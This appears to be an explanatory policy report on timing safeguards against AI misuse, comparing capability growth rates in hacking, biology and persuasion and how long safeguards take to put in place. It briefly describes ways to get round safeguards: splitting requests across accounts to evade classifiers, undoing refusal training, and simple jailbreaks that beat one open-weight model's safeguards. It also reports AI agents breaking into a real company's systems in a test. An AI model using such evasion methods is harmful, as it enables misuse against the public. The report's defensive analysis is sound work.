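# Matching safeguards against AI misuse to how fast each dangerous capability grows

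## What does it mean to match safeguards to capability growth?

Matching safeguards to capability growth means measuring how fast each dangerous ability of artificial intelligence (AI) grows and using the result to decide which safeguards against misuse to build and when to start. AI systems appear to improve at different speeds in hacking, biology and persuasion, and the safeguards in each field take different lengths of time to put in place.

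Two events in November 2026 show how much those lengths of time can differ. On November 17, the security firm Calif published a serious flaw in Java, which many business servers run on. The maintainers released fixes that afternoon, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). On November 5, the White House had issued a new policy on orders for synthetic DNA, which a malicious buyer could use to build a dangerous virus. According to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy came 15 months after the deadline in the executive order behind it, will not take full force until October 2027, and binds only buyers who take federal research money.

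The contrast is real but somewhat overstated. The Java timeline starts at publication, but someone had found the flaw earlier, and every company still has to replace Java wherever it runs, including the copies packed inside other software. According to Lee's *PHP vulnerabilities*, researchers found a pair of flaws in PHP, a language behind a large share of the world's websites, in August 2026, and the public got the patch on October 21. The DNA timeline could also start much earlier than the latest order. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, dates the first comprehensive federal guidance on screening DNA orders to 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) goes back further, to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, and describes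 what followed as a progression of reactive steps. Even with these earlier starting points, the PHP patch took about two months, while DNA screening has taken the better part of two decades.

### The basic terms

Six terms recur throughout the subject.

- *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. A swindler who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails misuses it; a nurse who trusts a chatbot's wrong dosage does not.
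- *Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools available. If one novice in ten completes a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and three in ten do so with a chatbot as well, the uplift is 20 percentage points.
- *Time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at jobs that take a professional two hours, however long the model itself needs.
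- *Doubling time* is the time in which a measured capability doubles. If that two-hour horizon reaches four hours after four months, the doubling time is four months.
- *Lead time* is the time from the decision to adopt a safeguard until it works in practice. For the DNA policy, counting from the executive order of May 2025 to October 2027, it is about 29 months.
- *Adaptation buffer* is the time between the first appearance of a capability in leading models and its wide availability. If one company's model can find a certain kind of software flaw this spring, and anyone can download an equally able model next spring, the buffer is a year.

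The last term comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner estimates that it often takes only a couple of years for the hardware required to go from a world-class computing cluster to a good gaming chip. During this buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon have. Delaying public release makes the buffer end later, and a good forecast makes it start earlier, because defenders can begin preparing before the capability arrives. People disagree about how much to rely on delay and how much on adapting society.

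### From access to damage

Safeguards can act at several points along what Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the misuse chain. First, someone acquires the capabilities that the misuse requires, from AI and other sources. They then carry out the misuse, which harms people. Finally, others respond by punishing the culprit, compensating victims or changing the rules.

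Damage from misuse also has stages. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates the initial harm from its later impact. In its example, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing messages, which are deceptive emails tailored to one recipient. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files, and the impact occurs when a foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon. The company still has a chance to act between the two.

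Refusals and classifiers act near the start of the chain, when someone with access to a model tries to get dangerous help from it. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and they run a second model, the classifier, over questions and answers to block what slips through. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the weaknesses of both in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). Refusal training changes a model's behavior but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so anyone who can retrain the model can undo it, and cleverly worded prompts can get around it. Classifiers can miss a request that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces or spread over several accounts, and they also block some honest scientists.

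Restricted access works one step earlier, by limiting who gets the model. A company can check identities, release a new system first to a small group under close watch, or keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it only by sending requests. That last choice supports most of the others. Users could run early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on their own machines and switch off the safety filter by removing a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell add in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that nobody can undo the release of such a model, even if severe harm follows.

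Physical chokepoints can stop misuse at the stage where someone has to make something. In 2021, two researchers took a drug discovery program and reversed its scoring so that it rewarded toxicity. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including some it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, which limited what controls on models could have done. But the molecules can't harm anyone until someone makes them, so Anderljung and Hazell think that measures outside AI, such as screening by companies that synthesize chemicals to order, probably matter more in this case. Screening DNA orders works on the same principle. Influence campaigns need social media accounts that look authentic, which is a bottleneck too, though not a physical one.

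Monitoring addresses misuse as it happens. The developer, or a social media platform, looks at what an account does over weeks rather than at single requests, and then cuts it off or reports it. This sometimes conflicts with refusing requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a refusal may push a malicious user to change approach and become harder to detect, so a developer might prefer to keep watching.

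Stronger defenses in society act last, affecting whether the attempt succeeds and how much harm it does. In the phishing case, Bernardi and colleagues suggest staff training, warning tools, tight limits on who can open sensitive files, and false documents planted on the server to mislead whoever buys the stolen files. Patching is another such defense. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), a post for Google's Project Zero security team, divides it into triage, writing the fix, testing, review by partners, delivery and activation, and a delay at any stage leaves users exposed. These defenses are slow and expensive to spread, but their great advantage is that they work whatever model the attacker used, including one that nobody supervises.

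Safeguards near the start of the chain tend to be blunt. A developer who blocks every question about viruses stops vaccine researchers along with terrorists. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and offer a way to score it, which in slightly simplified wording is

$$\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}} \times \frac{\text{harm per misuse}}{\text{value per use}} \times \frac{\text{share of misuses caught}}{\text{share of uses blocked}} \times \frac{\text{effect on a caught misuse}}{\text{effect on a blocked use}}$$

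If the result is above 1, the harm the safeguard prevents exceeds the value it destroys. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a misuse, and the average misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as the average use does good. The first two terms multiply to 0.01. If a filter catches 90% of misuses and wrongly blocks 1% of honest uses, the third term is 90. If it stops whatever it catches, the fourth term is 1. The result is 0.9, so the value the filter destroys slightly exceeds the harm it prevents.

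Growth in a model's ability strengthens the case for a filter only where harm grows faster than benefit. If the model improves until each misuse does ten times the harm, the same filter's score rises from 0.9 to 9, and the filter is clearly worth having. This is the intuition behind tying safeguards to growth. But if the model's legitimate uses also become ten times as valuable, the score stays at 0.9.

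### The proposal and what it needs

The proposal is to measure how fast AI improves in each dangerous field and to choose the type and timing of safeguards accordingly. Where AI's ability doubles every few months, planners would favor measures they can deploy and revise quickly. In slower fields, they would have time for laws, equipment and international agreements.

If a capability stands at *h* today, doubles every *d* months and becomes dangerous at *H*, it will reach *H* in *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months. For example, suppose a model's time horizon is one hour today and experts expect serious trouble at 16 hours, which is four doublings away. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 16 hours in 16 months, and a safeguard begun today with a lead time of 24 months will arrive eight months late. If it doubles every eight months, it will reach 16 hours in 32 months, and the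 same safeguard will arrive eight months early.

The adaptation buffer changes the answer, because if the capability takes another year to spread beyond the leading companies, the late safeguard is in place four months before the general public can use the capability. During that year, only the leading companies' customers can use it, and those companies can refuse, monitor and ban them. Safeguards in the model can therefore protect against misuse during the buffer while slower work continues outside the model, which is probably the most useful thing planners can learn from comparing the speeds. This protection is temporary, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a developer's own safeguards may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without any.

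The calculation takes three things for granted.

Growth measures have to be comparable across fields. Hours of hacking work, marks on a biology exam and changes of opinion after a conversation with a chatbot have no common unit, so an apparent difference in growth rates may only reflect how the tests were designed.

Matching safeguards to capability growth requires knowing how long each safeguard takes to put in place. The Java and PHP cases show that even a patch's lead time depends on when one starts counting, and for a policy that no government has yet written, precedent may be the only basis for an estimate.

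Forecast errors also have to be tolerable. In the example, mistaking a doubling time of eight months for one of four moves the danger point by 16 months. This hardly matters for a safeguard that takes three weeks, since planners can wait and watch, but it is critical for one that takes two years, because they must commit before the measurements have settled. The method is therefore least reliable for the slowest safeguards, which most need an early start.

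### Why a higher score is not equal harm

Even a perfect measure of capability growth would only describe how well a model does on a test, while harm depends on every step of an attack. Suppose an attack has four steps: design, getting materials, production and release. An attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding at design and a 10% chance at each of the others. If the steps were independent, which in real attacks they are not, the attack would succeed about once in 5,000 tries. An AI system that raises the chance at design to 80% would raise this to once in 1,250. If the attacker instead had a 90% chance at each of the other steps, the same improvement in design would raise the chance of a successful attack from about 15% to 58%. A test of design skill would show the same gain in both cases, but the increase in expected harm is far larger in the second. A small gain that removes the last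 obstacle can therefore matter more than a large gain that leaves a bigger obstacle in place.

Laboratory biology seems to be one area where obstacles remain. Homeland Security News Wire summarizes an analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND of why language models did not improve novices' performance in a 2025 laboratory study. The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice, so the novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to pass on in writing, was not the only barrier. This was one study, and later models may well give better advice. Still, the questions a novice asks in the lab differ from exam questions, so a model's exam score does not show how a novice using it will fare.

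Capability growth can also help defenders. The PHP flaws went unnoticed for more than a decade until two security firms, Wiz and Calif, separately found them with the help of leading AI models. Lee reports that Wiz estimated one of its researchers had done in a week what would have taken a world-class team months. Cloudflare, which shields websites from attack, saw some attacks before the patch came out, but the maintainers already had a fix. The models' test scores don't show whether defenders or criminals will find such flaws first.

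## Does AI improve at different speeds in hacking, biology and persuasion?

Probably, but the evidence is far better for hacking than for biology or persuasion. Two groups have measured doubling times of 4.7 and 5.7 months for AI's hacking ability. In biology, models have rapidly improved on written tests, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit for novices who used them. Persuasion experiments measure shifts in opinion, which don't obviously convert into a doubling time.

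### Why verifiability might set the pace

One explanation for uneven progress is that AI improves fastest where success is easy to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law" in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. His examples include a sudoku, which takes a while to solve but moments to check, and a new diet, which takes a minute to invent but would take researchers years to test for health benefits.

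The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker scores each one, and the developer adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the checker needs a second, a developer can run millions of attempts. If it needs three weeks and a technician, the developer gets a handful. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, describes the same idea as the extent to which an AI can "practice". Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

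- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions as better or worse, rather than only passing or failing them.

Much of hacking meets these conditions. A program written to break into a test server either gets in or doesn't, a computer can tell which within seconds, and a developer can run thousands of copies of the server at once. Laboratory biology doesn't meet the conditions for speed and scale, because cells take days to grow and every test uses up materials and someone's time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, and biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

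Wei's own evidence for the law is fairly weak. He points out that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and that nearly all of them are easy to check. But he also notes that a benchmark that is hard to check would be unlikely to become popular, so the solved benchmarks would be easy to check whether or not the law were true. Wei also doesn't measure how much faster progress gets as checking gets easier, so the law can help predict which field will move faster but can't be used to estimate a doubling time.

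Abilities are also easier to measure when their results are easy to check. Researchers can test a new model's hacking skills in days, so they have a growth curve for hacking but not for laboratory biology. Some of the apparent difference in speed may reflect how often researchers test each ability.

Carter Musheno applies the idea to misuse in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that cyber threats are developing faster than others because AI training favors skills that are easy to validate, such as coding, and because hacking takes place entirely online. Easy validation affects how fast the ability grows, while the online setting affects how quickly the ability leads to harm. Only the second reason applies to propaganda, which also spreads online, because no computer can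 check in seconds whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has estimated more than once how fast AI hacking ability is growing. Its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI assembled a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system. It estimated how long a human expert would need for each task by timing experts on over a third of the tasks and relying on experts' guesses for the rest.

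AISI then ran the models on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads or writes.) It used the results to calculate each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, AISI fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time.

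In November 2025, the time horizon was estimated to double every eight months. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 and the faster one by about 5.9. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

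By that time, the test had become too easy to settle the question. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model passes nearly every task, researchers can only estimate a minimum for its time horizon.

AISI keeps the token limit so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon. The estimate is also based on few models, but the estimate from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model.

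Lyptus Research arrived at a similar growth rate. In June 2025, Sean Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks and found that hacking ability was doubling roughly every five months. That work led to the formation of Lyptus, which Peters describes as a not-for-profit research group based in Australia. Lyptus then ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated that hacking ability had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

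The agreement between AISI and Lyptus is encouraging, but both use time horizons, so they would share any flaw in that measure. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that take people little time and easily completes others that people find hard, so the time an expert needs is an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI. AISI uses an 80% success rate and Lyptus uses 50%, so readers can compare their growth rates but not their time horizons.

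The time horizons vary much more between studies than the growth rates do. In Peters's first study, the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes. In the Lyptus study, the best models reached about three hours, 30 times as long. That is almost five doublings in less than a year, when a five-month doubling time would predict about two. Much of the gap probably comes from the change of method, since the first study gave models only one attempt at each task.

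A model's measured horizon also depends heavily on how much computing it may use. Lyptus found that the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token limit increased from two million to ten million. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's growth rate. A planner who starts a forecast from the lower figure will therefore expect a dangerous level of ability about ten months later than one who starts from the higher figure, even if both use the same doubling time. A criminal willing to pay for more tokens is not bound by the researchers' limit.

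These tasks also leave out parts of a real attack. In AISI's second kind of test, the cyber range, a model has to attack a small simulated company network over many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. But in both ranges the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

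In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler settings no longer challenge the models. Such tests are more complex and expensive to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Wei's idea that AI improves faster at tasks that are easier to check also applies within hacking. It is easier to check whether an AI got into an undefended system than whether it stayed unnoticed by a competent security team, so AI may improve more slowly at staying unnoticed. However, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, the AI company Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

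### Biology

The most widely used written test of dangerous biology skills is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. A typical question describes how someone has been growing a virus and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with PhDs scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. One version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9% in June 2024, and the next scored 33.6% that October. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 43.8%. About a year later, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

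This fast progress fits the verifiability argument. Once experts have written down the right answers, a computer can mark a virology exam as easily as it can run code. But exam scores can't give a doubling time comparable to the one for hacking, because the scale stops at 100%. A score of 61% can't double, and growth has to slow as models approach the limit, however capable they become.

Biology novices who took the test with help from language models scored 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone. Some novices may have used older models, but much of the models' ability probably also failed to carry over to the people using them.

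Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the laboratory work itself. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that usually block dangerous answers. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models.

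The participants then worked independently on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

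Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This does not show that AI was useless, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

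Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Their other measures lean towards a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and did so about six days earlier. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for these novices and these models.

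The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because participants had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and practiced the steps separately rather than as one continuous process. In other ways it may understate the danger, since someone with more experience, or with AI tools built specifically for biology, could do better.

The models in this trial often gave wrong advice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to see how much that mattered. It focuses on the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method and then do the work by hand.

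Hands-on skill may have been less of an obstacle than the original analysis suggested. It looked like the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who had requested the correct pieces succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had a combination that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 in 29), rather than 21% (12 in 56).

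The higher figure may be an overestimate, because people who chose the right pieces of DNA may also have been more careful in the laboratory, and the others might have failed there anyway. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so a new trial might well find more uplift. Choosing pieces of DNA is a purely computational step, so a developer can check the answer without a laboratory. The verifiability argument would predict that models get better at such steps first.

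Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, partly because such trials take so much work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that this trial required the dedicated focus of a four-person team for over a year. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model while the participants were still in the laboratory. The results of such a trial can therefore be out of date, while AISI can test a new hacking model soon after getting access to it.

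Newer computer-based tests of laboratory judgment are quicker to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next, then scored each agent's choice against the laboratory's decision. The best two agents, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

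LabBench is a small test from a company, Gamow Labs, and each agent tried each task only once. It also treats the laboratory's own decision as the right answer, though another experiment might have worked as well. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a larger test of 100 routine tasks, in which agents interpret raw experimental data. Professional scientists seem to have the same experience as the novices. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

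### Persuasion

A persuasion experiment usually compares two groups of people. One group rates how strongly they agree with a statement, talks with a chatbot that argues for it, and then rates their agreement again. The control group does the same but talks with the chatbot about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average shifts. If the first group moves from 40 to 48 on a 100-point scale and the control group moves from 40 to 41, the effect is seven points.

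Persuasion is harder to verify than hacking but easier than laboratory biology. An online survey can return a result within minutes and run with thousands of people at once. The trouble is that people's ratings move for all sorts of reasons, so it takes many participants to tell two models apart. Suppose individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two models at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed for each model is about

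$$n \approx 2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{20}{1}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}300$$

AISI, by contrast, doesn't need new human participants for each hacking model, since it can reuse its estimates of how long experts take.

A developer could get around this by training a second model to predict which replies change people's minds, then using its scores to train the chatbot. Each reply could then be scored almost instantly. But the chatbot would learn to produce whatever the predictor scores highly, which may drift away from what persuades real people, and detecting that drift would take another round of experiments.

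AI can become more persuasive through a bigger model, extra training aimed at persuasion, or better prompts (the instructions a user gives the model). Researchers can separate these effects by comparing large and small models with the same training and prompt, one model before and after persuasion training, and several prompts on a single model. A study that tests only each company's newest product mixes the three effects.

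The choice of safeguards depends heavily on whether gains in persuasion come mostly from model size or from training and prompting. If they come mostly from size, persuasion should improve whenever companies train bigger models, and the most persuasive models will stay for a while with the few companies that can afford them. If they come mostly from training or prompting, someone could make a small open-weight model highly persuasive without waiting for the next generation. Restricting access to the leading models would then do little, and general AI progress would be a poor guide to progress in persuasion.

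Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 randomized experiment on political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues among trials that have often produced surprising results compared with computer-only benchmarks. But even a good estimate of how much a conversation changes people's views would not show whether voters would have that conversation, because participants in an experiment have agreed to talk to the chatbot and voters can scroll past it. CSIS makes a similar point about propaganda, which AI can generate at scale but which still needs an audience and a way onto the platforms where people will see it.

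### How the three fields compare

The measures for the three fields have no common unit, so any ranking of the fields by speed is a judgment. The table separates written biology from laboratory biology because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Field | Measure | Trend | Quality of the evidence | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Length of task a model completes, in expert working time | Doubling every 4.7 months (AISI, since late 2024) or 5.7 months (Lyptus, since 2024); later models beat AISI's trend | Fairly good: two groups, many tasks, but few long ones, and the best models now pass almost all of AISI's | Active defenders; attackers with bigger token budgets |
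| Biology, written | Share of virology questions answered correctly | From 43.8% in April 2025 to 55–61% about a year later | Moderate: the same test over time, but a score that can't pass 100% | Hands-on work; a novice's ability to use the answers |
| Biology, laboratory | Share of novices who complete three core tasks | None: one trial, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without | Randomized, but with very few successes and mid-2025 models | Newer models; experienced users; obtaining materials |
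| Persuasion | Shift in opinion compared with a control group | No doubling time | Noisy, and sensitive to model size, training and prompting | Finding an audience; whether the change lasts |

Hacking seems to be improving fastest, and written biology is also improving quickly. Laboratory biology is probably slower than both, but this is inferred from how long its checks take, because a single trial measures ability at only one point and estimating growth takes at least two trials. If a repeat with current models found a large effect, the ranking could change suddenly, but the result would not show whether the ability had grown steadily between trials or jumped. Persuasion is the hardest to rank because its speed may depend less on how good the newest models are than on how much effort people put into making an existing model persuasive.

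## How long do safeguards take, and how much time is there?

There is usually enough time for a software patch but not for a new law. Whether there is enough time for a safeguard that takes about two years depends on how fast the danger grows and how quickly it spreads. Planners can attempt the full calculation only for hacking, because it is the only one of the three fields with a measured doubling time.

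### The calculation

A capability with doubling time *D* reaches *k* times its present level after *D* × log₂ *k* months. The adaptation buffer, *B*, which lasts until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, comes on top. A safeguard with lead time *L*, begun today, is in time if

$$L \le D \times \log_2 k + B$$

Suppose hacking ability becomes dangerous at eight times today's level, which is three doublings away, and a safeguard takes 24 months. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time, 4.7 months and eight months, put the danger point 14.1 or 24 months from now. Judging by how far open-weight models have trailed, there is a buffer of about four to seven months after that. At the faster rate, the safeguard is needed within 18 to 21 months and arrives three to six months late. At the slower rate, it is needed within 28 to 31 months and arrives four to seven months early.

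AISI made those two estimates only three months apart. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months gives 17.1 months of growth. Adding the longest buffer brings the total to 24.1 months, so the safeguard would be ready with about three days to spare.

Because this example has three doublings to go, a one-month error in the doubling time shifts the result by three months, while a one-month error in the buffer shifts it by one. The threshold is also a guess. If serious trouble begins at 16 times today's level rather than eight, planners gain one more doubling, which is 4.7 or eight months and roughly as long as the whole buffer.

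If the leading models already have the dangerous ability, *k* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the growth rate no longer affects how much time there is. The buffer is the only time left to put the safeguard in place. The buffer also protects people only while the leading companies keep attackers out. A criminal who tricks a closed model into helping, or steals a copy of it, doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one.

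### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the institute's first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in hacking: four to seven months. AISI gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then looked for earlier closed models with about the same success rate. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

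The longer figure comes from one of AISI's cyber ranges, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on it as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag is probably a little shorter.

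These models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on the range cost about $85 with the comparable closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

For AI ability in general, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many benchmarks. Some of the difference from AISI's result comes from reporting, since Epoch AI gave an average and AISI gave a range across two kinds of test. The lower end of AISI's range is also four months.

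But open-weight models do seem to be further behind in hacking than they are in general. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's own index. Both figures come from the same institute, so a difference in method is a less likely explanation, although several new models came out between May and October. One possible reason is that a serious attack takes many steps, and AISI found the larger gap on that sort of test. Another is that developers of open-weight models may train with the popular general benchmarks in mind, but this is speculation. The lag differs between other abilities too. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, includes a lag of about seven months on reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

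The lag also depends on when one measures it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model to reach a given score until the first open-weight model with that score was free to download. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on December 1, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4. By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind because another 29 days had passed. The lag at release is the better figure for the adaptation buffer because it measures how long a capability took to become freely available. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders with early access to those models could have a longer buffer than the public dates suggest.

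Much of one such buffer has already passed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. According to Anthropic's post *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, but failed against Claude.

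Anthropic sells a competing product, so its account should be treated with some caution, and its buffer arguably hadn't quite ended. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, below Mythos Preview at 165, though they warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Still, a criminal needs only a model good enough for the attack, not the best one available in April. The 10,000 figure also counts flaws that defenders found, and some of those will have remained unfixed after GLM-5.3 came out.

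The lag may change. In hacking, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so it had narrowed by mid-2026. In general ability, Epoch AI's earlier average was three months, so that lag had widened slightly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag for Chinese models could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips and better defenses against distillation (training one model on the output of another).

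### Lead times of real safeguards

The lead times of actual safeguards range from hours to three years. The table measures each lead time from the clearest available date, which isn't always when somebody first saw the problem.

| Safeguard | Start and end | Lead time | What is still missing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update to a company's classifier | Developers rarely publish dates | Probably days to weeks (an estimate) | Other companies' models |
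| Emergency patch, Java | Flaw and fix both public on November 17, 2026 | Hours | Installation by every user |
| Emergency patch, PHP | August 2026 to October 21, 2026 | About two months | Installation by every user |
| New vaccine, Covid-19 | Virus genome in January 2020 to first British authorization on December 2, 2020 | About 11 months | Doses for most of the population |
| US rule on synthetic DNA orders | Executive order in May 2025 to full force in October 2027 | About 29 months | Buyers without federal money |
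| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Entry into force on December 10, 2024, to full application on December 11, 2027 | 36 months | Most products already on sale |

A developer can update a classifier quickly because it runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can retrain it on examples of a new trick and switch every customer to the new version at once. Building a classifier for a new kind of danger takes longer, since someone has to decide what to block and check how many honest users it would stop. Neither an updated classifier nor a new one helps once the same ability is available in an open-weight model.

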